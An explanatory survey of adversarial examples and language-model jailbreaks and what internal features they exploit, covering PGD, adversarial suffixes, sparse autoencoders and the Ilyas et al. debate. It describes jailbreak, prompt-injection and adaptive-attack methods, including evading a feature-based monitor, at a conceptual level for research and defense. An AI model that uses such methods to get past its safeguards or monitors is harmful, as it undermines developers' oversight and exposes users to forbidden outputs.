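# Tracing adversarial examples and jailbreaks to the internal features they exploit

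## What are adversarial examples, jailbreaks and internal features?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong while a person would still judge it correctly. In the textbook case, pixel changes too faint for anyone to notice can make an image classifier, a network that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list, mislabel a photograph it had labeled correctly. Language models have a related weakness. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes such a model comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse.

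Adversarial examples and jailbreaks are easier to produce than to explain. One line of research looks inside the network for the units or directions that an attack acts on, and it has three competing explanations. Attacks may flip patterns in the data that predict the label but break under tiny changes. They may exploit quirks of one trained model. Or they may exploit superposition, in which a network's layers represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap. Which explanation is right matters for defense, because a weakness that comes from the data should return in the next network trained on the same data, while a quirk of one model might not.

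### How small changes add up

The term "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network output a chosen wrong label. They got AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, to label a range of photographs "ostrich" without visibly altering them, though it had classified the originals correctly. In a test on handwritten digits, a classifier was still right about half the time when random noise made the digits hardly readable, but adversarial changes roughly one-sixteenth as large brought its accuracy to zero. The direction of a change therefore matters much more than its size. Many of the altered images also fooled networks that had a different design or were trained on a separate set of images, an effect researchers call transfer.

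The usual formal definition, as Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, state it, takes a classifier $f$, an input $x$ and a size limit $\varepsilon$. A changed input $x' = x + \delta$ is an adversarial example if

$$\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') \ne f(x).$$

In a targeted attack, the second condition becomes $f(x') = y_{\text{target}}$, where $y_{\text{target}}$ is a label the attacker picks beforehand. The subscript $p$ specifies how to measure the size of the change. With $p = \infty$, the most common choice for images, the limit applies to the largest change in any single pixel value. A typical limit is 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-level scale of an ordinary image file. The formula doesn't include the requirement that a person would still judge the picture correctly. Researchers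 choose $\varepsilon$ small enough to assume that this holds.

Why should eight steps of brightness matter at all? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, answered with simple arithmetic. Take a single linear unit, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. A small color image of 32 by 32 pixels with three color channels has 3,072 values. Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. The attacker raises each value by 8/255 where the weight is positive and lowers it by 8/255 where the weight is negative. Each change moves the output by only about 0.0003, but all 3,072 push the same way, and the total is

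$$\tfrac{8}{255} \times 0.01 \times 3{,}072 \approx 0.96.$$

If the unit's output normally lies between −1 and 1 and its sign decides the label, a shift of that size toward the other label can flip nearly every answer. Changes of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel, typically moving the output by about 0.017. In general the shift is $\varepsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average weight size, so it grows with the number of inputs even if the change to each one stays the same. Goodfellow and his coauthors tried this on a simple linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, at a much larger limit of 0.25 that still left the digits legible.

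"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same attack to work. The arithmetic doesn't explain why training produces weights that respond to such directions, and the competing explanations disagree about this.

For a deep network the attacker cannot simply read the right signs off the weights. The gradient supplies them instead. Training lowers a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the output is, and the gradient gives the effect of a slight change in each pixel on that loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack on image models, uses it over and over:

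$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)}, y)\right)\right).$$

At each step the attacker computes the gradient of the loss $L$ for the correct label $y$ and moves every pixel value by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then limits each value to within $\varepsilon$ of the original. A run may take 50 steps and repeat the process from several random starting points.

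Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) largely established PGD's reputation in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They started it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the runs ended at different altered images with very similar losses. They therefore conjectured that an attacker using only gradients would rarely do much better than PGD, though they could not rule out rare inputs with much higher losses that the search had missed.

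### Jailbreaks and adversarial suffixes

The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak as an attack in which the user tries to use the prompt to get around restrictions on the model's output. In prompt injection, a related problem, the attacker is often a third party who plants instructions in a web page or document that the model will process. NIST sorts hand-written jailbreaks by the weakness they rely on. Some exploit the conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse. Others put a request in a form that the model can handle but that its safety training did not cover.

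People also find jailbreaks by automated search. Such a search can produce an adversarial suffix, a string, often meaningless to a human reader, that the attacker adds to the end of a request. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) showed that a single suffix could work across many requests. Suffixes found using small open models also worked on commercial chatbots of the time, often on some and seldom on others. As with images, this transfer raises the question of what separately trained models have in common that one attack can exploit.

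Jailbreaks are only partly analogous to adversarial images. A jailbreak need not be a small change, because a person can rewrite the whole prompt, and the $\varepsilon$ in the formal definition has no agreed counterpart in text. There is also no single correct label, so someone has to judge whether the reply complies with the forbidden request. Adversarial suffixes are the jailbreaks most similar to adversarial images, since an optimizer adds text and leaves the original request intact. An explanation that holds for image classifiers may therefore apply to suffixes but not to a jailbreak that works by telling the model a story.

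### Activations, directions and two meanings of "feature"

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer outputs a list of numbers, its activations. A neuron is one entry in that list. If the list has 512 entries, the activations for an input are a point in a 512-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a fixed combination of neurons. Researchers measure how far an input's activations $h$ point along a direction $v$ by taking the dot product $v^{\top}h$, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.

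Directions turned out to be at least as informative as neurons. Szegedy and his coauthors collected the images that most excited a single unit and the images that most excited a random direction, and the two collections had equally recognizable themes. Much later work assumes that a network represents a property of the input, such as "this text is in French", as a direction $v_j$, and that the activations are roughly a weighted sum,

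$$h(x) \approx \sum_j a_j(x)\, v_j,$$

where $a_j(x)$ is the strength of property $j$ in input $x$. In interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, "feature" usually means one of these directions. The term used here is internal feature.

The other meaning comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. For them a feature is any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. "How furry is this image?" would be one. With two classes, labeled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and with $f$ scaled to average zero, the feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

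$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0.$$

It is robust if it stays useful when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\inf_{\delta} \; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\,\right] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0.$$

A non-robust feature is useful because it helps classify ordinary pictures, but it is not robust because small adversarial changes can make it count against the correct label. These definitions depend on the data and the allowed changes, not on any particular network, so a feature in this sense is called a data feature.

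The two senses of "feature" overlap. The activation along an internal direction is a number computed from the input, so it formally counts as a feature under Ilyas and colleagues' definition too. When they move from theory to real networks, they treat the activations just before the final output as the features in use. But a pattern in the data that predicts the label isn't always an internal feature, because a given network may have no direction for it. An internal feature's activation can also jump under attack for reasons unrelated to any predictive pattern, such as overlap with neighboring features.

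"Attacks exploit features" can therefore mean two things. If it refers to data features, it is a strong claim about the dataset, with consequences for every network trained on it. The claim is close to trivial for internal features, since an attack that changes the output must change some activations on the way. The interesting question about internal features is which directions in activation space change, and whether those changes cause the change in output.

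### Finding internal features and testing them

Researchers have to find a network's internal features themselves. Individual neurons are poor candidates because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second model that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model Anthropic released that year.

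An SAE works in two stages. An encoder computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary and sets negative values to zero: $f_i = \text{ReLU}(w_i^{\top}h + b_i)$. A decoder then rebuilds the activations by adding up the features' directions $d_i$ in proportion to those strengths, $\hat{h} = b + \sum_i f_i d_i$. Training minimizes

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \|d_i\|.$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes every active feature, which pushes most strengths to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token (a word or piece of a word), and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

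Researchers then name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to a misspelled variable name in Python, to similar mistakes in two other programming languages, and to division by zero. It did not respond to a spelling mistake in English prose, so "error in code" seems a fair name for it.

An SAE feature is best treated as a hypothesis about the network, to be tested by changing the feature. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, so that they could check which features SAEs recovered. In their more realistic setting, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance, and the best design recovered 43%. On real language models, SAEs with some parts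 held at or near random values scored almost as well as normal ones on standard tests, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, for instance. Paulo and Belrose, cited in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), also trained the same SAE from different random starting points and found that only about 30% of the features recurred.

Ablation and steering are the two basic ways of doing that. In ablation, the researcher removes a feature from the activations while the model runs and sees whether the behavior disappears. In steering, the researcher adds the feature, or holds it at a chosen strength, and sees whether the behavior appears. When Templeton and colleagues held the code-error feature high, the model responded to correct code with an invented error message. When they held it at a large negative value, the model responded to faulty code with the output that the corrected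 program would have given. These experiments showed that the feature affects the model's behavior, whereas the earlier ones had shown only that it responds to errors.

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that ablation tests whether a component is necessary for a behavior, while inserting the component's activity into a run that lacks it tests whether the component is sufficient. Researchers often treat evidence for one as evidence for the other. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that a successful insertion does not prove that researchers have found the only mechanism, since other routes through the network may produce the same effect. Steering experiments also sometimes push a feature to several times its highest natural value, and a feature that can control the output at that strength may have little effect at the levels an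 attack produces.

### Three grades of diagnosis

Suppose, then, that someone claims to have traced an attack to an internal feature. The evidence can come in three grades.

The weakest evidence that an attack exploits a feature is that the feature changes under attack. The researcher runs the model on the normal input and the attacked one, then compares the feature's activations. This helps find candidate features, but a successful attack may change many features, and perhaps most of those changes are side effects.

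Better evidence comes from restoring the feature's normal value while the model processes the attacked input, and finding that the correct label or the refusal returns. This shows that the feature affects the outcome, but the test still needs a control. Pushing a language model hard enough along its refusal direction, the direction that separates requests it refuses from requests it answers, might make it refuse everything, attacked or not. Such a result would show that the direction strongly affects refusal, but not that the attack had acted on it. A convincing reversal uses a change about as large as the one the attack caused and leaves behavior on ordinary inputs unchanged.

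The most demanding grade is prediction, in which the researcher uses the feature to say in advance which attacks will work, on which inputs or against which models, and then checks. Explanations fitted to known attacks tend to fail this test. Prediction does not replace reversal, though, because a feature can help predict an attack even if intervening on it does not stop the attack. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes small models in which a certain attention pattern (attention moves information between positions in a text) predicted that the model would follow a certain rule on new kinds of input. Yet blocking the pattern could make the model follow the rule more strongly.

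### Adversarial training and adaptive attacks

The main defense for image models needs no diagnosis at all. Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs, made afresh as training goes on, together with the correct answers. Mądry and colleagues wrote its objective as

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

$\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $S$ for the set of allowed changes, such as all those within $\varepsilon$. The inner maximization is the attack, which finds the change to each training input that raises the loss most. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the changed inputs. In practice, PGD performs the inner maximization. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes, their network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attack they ran. NIST lists lower accuracy on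 ordinary inputs among the method's drawbacks. Because the objective doesn't refer to features or causes, adversarial training is a natural baseline for judging defenses that start from a diagnosis of why attacks work.

The formula also shows why it is hard to know whether a defense works. A defense must withstand the *worst* allowed change, but an experiment tests only the changes that a particular search finds. When an attack fails, there may be no harmful change to find, or the search may have been too weak. Researchers have repeatedly learned that the best available way to tell which is an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defense. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defenses of language models against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attack success rates originally reported were near zero for most of these defenses,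 but adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of them.

Defenses based on interpretability research need this test as much as other defenses do. If a defense monitors one internal feature to detect attacks, an attacker who knows this can look for inputs that succeed while the feature's reading stays normal. Whether such inputs exist depends on whether attacks must use that feature or can succeed in other ways. Experiments on attacks created before the defense cannot determine this.

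## Do adversarial perturbations carry patterns that predict the label?

Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a dog until a classifier labels it "cat". The alteration may exploit a quirk of that classifier and have nothing to do with cats, or it may add a faint pattern that real photographs of cats also contain. In the second case, another network should be able to learn something about cats from the pattern. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training new networks on altered images with the attacker's labels. Hardly any of those labels matched what the pictures showed, yet the new networks classified unaltered photographs far better than chance.

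They concluded that models are vulnerable because they are sensitive to features that also predict the label on new data. The experiment is the main evidence that the cause lies in the data, but critics have proposed several other explanations for its result.

### Why ordinary training uses fragile features

The argument builds on the definitions of data features given earlier. For a useful non-robust feature, the correlation with the label is positive on ordinary inputs and negative after the attacker's worst allowed changes. A classifier, in this framework, is a weighted vote among features:

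$$C(x) = \text{sgn}\Big(b + \sum_{f} w_f \, f(x)\Big).$$

The simplest training loss is the negative of the average agreement between the vote and the label, $-\mathbb{E}[\,y\,(b + \sum_f w_f f(x))\,]$. This loss doesn't depend on robustness, so if furriness and some invisible pixel pattern correlate equally well with "cat", putting weight on either one lowers the loss by the same amount. An attacker can then flip the invisible pattern, along with others like it, to change the vote. Adversarial training computes the loss after the attacker's worst change, when a non-robust feature counts against the right answer, so putting weight on that feature raises the loss.

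The framework could also explain why attacks transfer between networks. If the fragile patterns are properties of the data, two networks trained separately on similar data will probably both use them, so an attack that flips them to fool one network should also fool the other.

### Training on relabeled adversarial examples

The experiment runs as follows.

1. Train a standard network on the original training set.
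2. For each training image $x$ with correct label $y$, pick a target class $t$. Use PGD to find a nearby image that the network assigns to $t$:

$$x_{adv} = \underset{\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon}{\arg\min}\; L(x', t).$$

3. Put the pair $(x_{adv}, t)$ into a new training set.
4. Train a new network from scratch on the new set alone, then test it on the original test images, which nobody has altered, with their correct labels.

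To a person, the new training set looks like the old one with the wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues limited the Euclidean length of each change ($p = 2$) to 0.5, with pixel values between 0 and 1. If a change of that length were spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, each value would move by a little over two steps on the 256-level scale. They also used Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs sorted into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect. Guessing would score about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 11% on Restricted ImageNet.

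| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed target classes | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the random version, $t$ is equally likely to be any class, so the visible content of an image barely helps predict its new label. In the fixed version, $t$ is always the class that follows $y$ in the dataset's numbering, so on CIFAR-10 every cat is labeled "deer" and every deer is labeled "dog".

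The fixed version gives lower accuracy but is the stronger test, because the visible shapes also predict the training labels perfectly. A network that learned "cat shapes mean deer" would fit its training data and then get nearly every test image wrong. To score 43.7%, the new network must have relied heavily on the perturbations, even though it could easily have learned the shapes instead.

Ilyas and colleagues checked how often the network took that alternative by scoring it against shifted test labels, where the correct answer for a cat is "deer". It scored 16.2%. They then rebuilt the fixed-target set, using an adversarially trained network to compute the perturbations. Small changes usually don't alter such a network's predictions, so these perturbations should contain little that helps predict the label. The network trained on this set scored 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the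 shifted ones, so it had learned the shapes. The result also doesn't seem to depend on the particular test photographs. On CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected later, the networks scored 55% with random targets and 44% with fixed ones.

Other groups have reproduced the effect, though its size varies. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, got 62.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, got 46.8% and 21.9%. With fixed targets, the margin over guessing has ranged from about 12 to 34 percentage points. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* proves the effect for a network with one hidden layer and training samples at right angles to one another. Under those conditions, even perturbations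 of a few pixels contain enough class information for a new network to generalize. The proof shows that the effect can arise in a simple setting, but because real photographs are not at right angles to one another, it doesn't establish how large the effect is in practice.

### Could the new network have learned from something else?

The journal *Distill* published comments on the experiment in August 2019, together with replies from the original team. Three of the comments concern what the new network learned.

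**Leakage of robust features.** Goh (2019) pointed out in *Robust Feature Leakage* that a perturbation can contain a faint trace of a robust feature. In an example from the replies, a robust feature equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can shift it by 0.1. After random relabeling, the feature has no average correlation with the new labels, but the attack moves it toward the new label each time, which creates a correlation of up to 0.1. A network can learn from that trace and then classify clean images of cats and dogs correctly, because the feature is at full strength there, without using any fragile feature.

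Goh measured a lower bound on this leakage. He trained a linear classifier on the relabeled CIFAR-10 images using only ten provably robust linear features, taken from a robust linear model. With random targets, it reached 23.5% accuracy on the clean test set. The total on CIFAR-10 was 63.3%, though Goh compares his result with 88%, which is the Restricted ImageNet score. Guessing accounts for 10 points of both CIFAR-10 scores. The result is a lower bound because more complex robust features could leak more.

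Fixed targets prevent this effect. In the cat-and-dog example, a dog relabeled "cat" starts at −1 and the attack raises it only to −0.9, so the feature still indicates "dog". Goh's linear classifier scored 6.81% on the fixed-target set, which is below chance, and he concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy in that version. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had designed the fixed-target set partly for this reason. The random-target scores, including the 87.9%, are therefore poor measures of how much non-robust features contribute, and the fixed-target scores are more reliable.

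**Learning from errors.** *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are not perturbed. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for two passes through the data, after which it classified about 63% of test images correctly. He then trained a new network on only the 18,768 training images that the first network got wrong, labeled with its wrong answers. The new network classified 49.7% of test images correctly. In another experiment, a network trained on handwritten digits assigned digit labels to pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labeled "8". A new network trained only on the clothing pictures and these labels then classified real handwritten digits with 91% accuracy.

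Wallace argued that both his results and the relabeling experiment are forms of distillation, in which one model learns by imitating another's outputs. The wrong labels come from a trained network and carry information about what it has learned. On this account, the new network's success is better evidence about the old network than about adversarial perturbations.

Engstrom and colleagues accepted much of this description but disputed that it was a rival explanation. They argued that the new network can't be copying weights, because the experiment works even when its architecture is different. It must be learning features from the old network, and if those features were useless on new images, they would be useless to the new network too. For example, a half-trained model might associate green backgrounds with frogs. It will label a horse on grass "frog", and a new model trained on that mistake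 will learn that green suggests "frog", which is often true. They also noted that Preetum Nakkiran, another commenter, had built adversarial examples that fooled the original network but that a new one learned almost nothing from. If any set of labels consistent with the old network were enough for distillation, his examples should have worked too.

The reply seems right on the main point, and one of Wallace's own demonstrations helps to show why. He gave 32 random points random labels, trained a small network to fit them, then trained a second network on adversarial examples for the first. The second network got 23 of the 32 original points right. The data had no pattern to find, so the second network must have recovered part of what the first had memorized. But he tested it on the same points the first network had trained on, whereas Ilyas and colleagues tested on photographs that neither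 network had seen, where memorized answers are no help. Wallace did establish that learning from wrong labels is not, by itself, evidence about perturbations. The evidence comes from the fixed-target version, in which imitating the first network on visible shapes would lead to wrong answers.

**Contaminated features.** Goh's other comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), concerns the definitions. For a linear feature $f(x) = a^{\top}x / \|a\|_{\Sigma}$, where $\|a\|_{\Sigma}$ scales the variance to one, the correlation under attack splits into two terms:

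$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] = \mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] - \varepsilon \frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_{\Sigma}}.$$

The first term on the right side is the feature's ordinary usefulness. The second is the most that an attack of size $\varepsilon$ can shift the feature ($\|a\|_*$ is the largest shift in $a^{\top}x$ per unit of change in $x$). Goh looked for useful but fragile features among the basic linear components of CIFAR-10 images of trucks and frogs. He found none, so he constructed some in two ways.

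One way to construct a useful non-robust feature was to add up many fragile components that are nearly useless individually but predictive together, which is close to what Ilyas and colleagues seem to have had in mind. The other was to mix a robust, useful component with a fragile, useless one. Suppose the mixture has a usefulness, or correlation with the label, of 0.3 and an attack can shift it by 0.5. Its correlation under attack is then −0.2, so it formally counts as a useful non-robust feature, although no part of it is both predictive and fragile.

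If real networks relied on such mixtures, adversarial examples would not need predictive patterns, because the attack would flip only the useless part. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that their definitions allow this but argued that their results exclude it. With fixed targets, the useful part of the mixture would still indicate the original class, so a new network would learn to associate it with the wrong label and fail on the test set. Goh had already made the same observation. The experiment therefore distinguishes two cases that the definitions do not, and in 2019 both sides considered a better definition an open problem.

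Engstrom and colleagues also narrowed the claim in their replies, saying they had never meant that adversarial examples cannot be bugs or that the dataset alone produces them. They argue that fixing bugs in models will not be enough as long as the models also use fragile patterns that help with the task. The relabeling result also does not establish how a network represents these patterns internally. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes the vulnerability to overlap between internal features.

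### Removing fragile features from the data

If fragile patterns in the data make networks vulnerable, removing those patterns should make networks less vulnerable, even with ordinary training. Ilyas and colleagues also tested this. They used an adversarially trained network to filter out the fragile patterns, because nobody can list the features in a photograph and delete the fragile ones by hand.

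Let $g(x)$ be that network's activations in the last layer before the output. For each training image $x$, they started from another training image $x_0$, picked without regard to the label of $x$. Over 1,000 gradient steps they changed it to solve

$$\min_{x_r} \|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2 .$$

The result $x_r$ keeps the label of $x$. The robust network's features have similar values on $x_r$ and $x$, so they should predict the label as well as before. All other features come from $x_0$, whose content is unrelated to the label. This is only approximately true, because changing $x_0$ to match one set of features may also change others.

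A network trained in the ordinary way on this "robust" dataset classified 85.4% of the original CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Under attacks of Euclidean size 0.25, it got 48.2% right, compared with 4.5% for a network with ordinary training on the original data and 82.5% for an adversarially trained one. The control experiment used the same procedure with a standard network as the filter. The resulting images mostly looked like their starting images $x_0$, so they again appeared mislabeled. A network trained on them had 87.7% accuracy on clean images and 0.8% under attack.

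The comparison keeps the training method the same and changes only the data. Engstrom and colleagues concluded from it that no standard part of training, such as the optimizer or a particular kind of layer, can be enough to cause vulnerability on every dataset. The argument works only if the gain in robustness is real, and later tests with stronger attacks found a much smaller gain.

### Do all networks find the same patterns?

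If the data explanation is right, adversarial examples made for one network should transfer best to the architectures that learn best from that network's perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-target set, which they had built using a ResNet-50, a common image network. They also trained all five normally and attacked them with adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50. The architectures that learned more from the fixed-target set were easier to fool, and this also held for attacks that aimed at a specific wrong label.

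This is evidence from prediction, the most demanding grade of diagnosis described earlier, but it rests on five data points. An architecture that closely resembles a ResNet-50 might do well on both measures even if the shared patterns don't come from the data.

A more serious challenge came from changing how networks learn. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argued that a real feature of images should help under any reasonable way of learning from them. They built robust and non-robust versions of two image sets using the filtering procedure above. They then trained networks on each version with four methods:

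- supervised learning, which uses the labels;
- contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar activations to different crops and distortions of the same image;
- masked image modeling, in which the network fills in hidden patches;
- diffusion, in which the network removes added noise.

Of the four methods, only supervised learning uses labels during the main training. To compare the methods, Li and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the features each network had learned, then divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached on the original images. They called this ratio relative usefulness and scored each version by its lowest ratio across the four methods. On CIFAR-10, the robust version scored 0.791 and the non-robust version 0.307. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the scores were 0.672 and 0.134. The non-robust version was useful mainly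 for supervised learning, and they called such features shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

Similarly, adversarial examples transferred well among three supervised architectures but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same. The poor transfer may be partly due to the attack rather than the networks. When Li and colleagues attacked the contrastive objective in its usual form, classification accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 70.3%. A simpler attack that pushed the activations away from their original values reduced accuracy to 33.2%, and an attack on the classification loss itself reduced it to 0.8%.

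Ilyas and colleagues define a useful feature as one that correlates with the label, and these results don't contradict such a correlation. Li and colleagues tested the filtered non-robust images, not the relabeled adversarial examples. The filtered images mostly show something unrelated to their label, and a method trained without labels will tend to learn what an image mostly shows rather than a faint pattern laid over it. So part of the gap may arise because the patterns are hard to learn without labels, and the patterns may still be present in natural photographs.

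Different training methods seem to pick up different fragile patterns from the same pictures, which undermines the stronger claim that these patterns are so basic to the data that every network will find them. Li and colleagues also extracted non-robust features from a contrastive network. A new contrastive network trained on these features reached 60%, but a supervised one reached only 19%. A vulnerability that comes from the data should therefore return in a new network that learns in a similar way, but perhaps not in others.

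### A model with two Gaussians

Ilyas and colleagues also analyzed a case simple enough to solve exactly. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input follows a normal distribution, $x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_*, \Sigma_*)$, whose mean depends on the class and whose covariance $\Sigma_*$ describes the spread in each direction. Standard training estimates the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ from the data, and the classifier predicts $\text{sign}(x^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu)$.

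The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ makes the classifier use Mahalanobis distance, which measures each direction in units of its natural spread. The attacker's limit uses Euclidean distance, which ignores spread. Vulnerability in this model comes from the mismatch between the two distances.

Suppose, for example, that an input consists of a coarse measurement, which averages $\pm 1$ depending on the class and has a standard deviation of 1, and a precise measurement, which averages $\pm 0.2$ with a standard deviation of 0.1. The precise measurement is the better predictor because its averages lie two standard deviations from zero, compared with one for the coarse measurement. The classifier weights each measurement by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 for the coarse measurement and 20 for the precise one. A typical input from the positive class scores $1 \times 1 + 20 \times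 0.2 = 5$. If an attacker lowers the coarse measurement by 0.3, the score drops to 4.7, but lowering the precise one by the same amount drops the score to −1 and flips the label. Both changes have the same Euclidean size, but the second shifts the better predictor, which the classifier is right to weight heavily, by three standard deviations.

The first theorem in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* puts a number on the mismatch. If the attacker pays a penalty of strength $C$ for the size of the change, the attack raises the loss by

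$$\text{tr}\Big[\big(I + (C\,\Sigma_* - I)^{-1}\big)^2\Big] - d,$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\text{tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries. With variances of 1 and 0.01, as in the example, and $C = 200$, the increase is about 3.01. If the same total variance is split equally between the two directions, it is about 0.04. In general, for a fixed total, the damage is smallest when the spread is equal in every direction, because the data's metric and the attacker's then agree up to scale.

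Adversarial training in this model learns the true means but a distorted covariance:

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma_* + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma_* + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma_*^2}.$$

The number $\lambda$ gets smaller as the attacker gets stronger, which blends in more of the identity matrix $I$, representing equal spread in every direction. The classifier then behaves as if the precise measurement were noisier than it is. With $\lambda = 10$, the weight on that measurement in the example falls from 20 times the weight on the coarse one to about 1.7 times. The robust classifier loses some real information but is harder to fool. A further theorem shows that the direction in which its output changes fastest can lie closer to the line between the two class averages. This may help explain why the gradients of adversarially trained networks often look more meaningful to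 people.

This proves that a classifier can be vulnerable even when it has no bug, has enough data, and has learned the true distribution exactly. The proof is for data drawn from two Gaussian distributions, which photographs may not resemble. Robustness also doesn't always reduce accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues describe a dataset on which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, although ordinary training produces a fragile one.

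In medical imaging, adversarial training, which discourages the use of fragile patterns, does seem to reduce accuracy. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) found that it lowered accuracy on a set of tissue images from 88.6% to 76.1%. They also repeated the relabeling experiment on five sets of medical images. The networks trained on the relabeled images beat guessing on all five, with 59% accuracy on the tissue images, where guessing gives 11%, and 82% on a two-class pneumonia set. The researchers chose target classes at random, so leakage of the kind Goh described may have inflated these relabeling results.

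When Mouton and colleagues blurred, compressed or otherwise degraded the test images, the order reversed. On the tissue images, the standard network fell to 24.9%, while the adversarially trained one scored 45.8%. Adversarial training gave the best results on degraded images in four of the five sets. This fits the idea that fragile patterns predict the label only when images come from the same source and are in the same condition, though adversarial training may also protect against blur and noise for other reasons.

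### What the fragile patterns might be

None of these experiments shows what a fragile pattern looks like. It could be an artifact that happens to correlate with a class in a particular dataset but has nothing to do with the object in the picture. Springer and colleagues proposed another possibility, that it is a small part of something people do see. For example, a network might recognize dogs partly by the texture of the nose. The shape of a whole dog survives small pixel changes, but a patch of nose texture may not. The texture would look like noise if it were seen alone, as a perturbation.

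To test this, they took networks that had trained only on relabeled adversarial examples and so should have learned only fragile patterns. They ran these networks on images they had rebuilt with the robust filtering procedure, in which only robust features should predict the label. If fragile patterns were separate artifacts, nothing the networks had learned would help them predict the labels, and they should score at or below chance.

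Most of them did better than guessing. On nine-class ImageNet images, networks trained with fixed targets scored between 22% and 24% on test sets filtered through adversarially trained networks, well above the 11% expected from guessing. On CIFAR-10 they scored 11% to 14%, slightly above the 10% expected from guessing. Both margins depend on the filter having removed every independent artifact, which the procedure cannot guarantee. Leftover artifacts could account for a margin of a few points, like the one on CIFAR-10.

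Tests of transfer better support the idea that fragile patterns are parts of visible ones. If they are, two networks may rely on different parts of the same dog, such as the nose and the ear, and an attack on the nose would fail on the network that relies on the ear. A network with slight adversarial training should rely more on the larger patterns that many networks share, so attacks designed against it should transfer better. Springer and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with several architectures. Attacks aimed at a specific wrong label hardly transferred from a standard network, but succeeded far more often when they came from a network trained against changes of size 1/16. Attacks aimed at any wrong label improved only slightly, and the advantage disappeared when the source network was much more robust.

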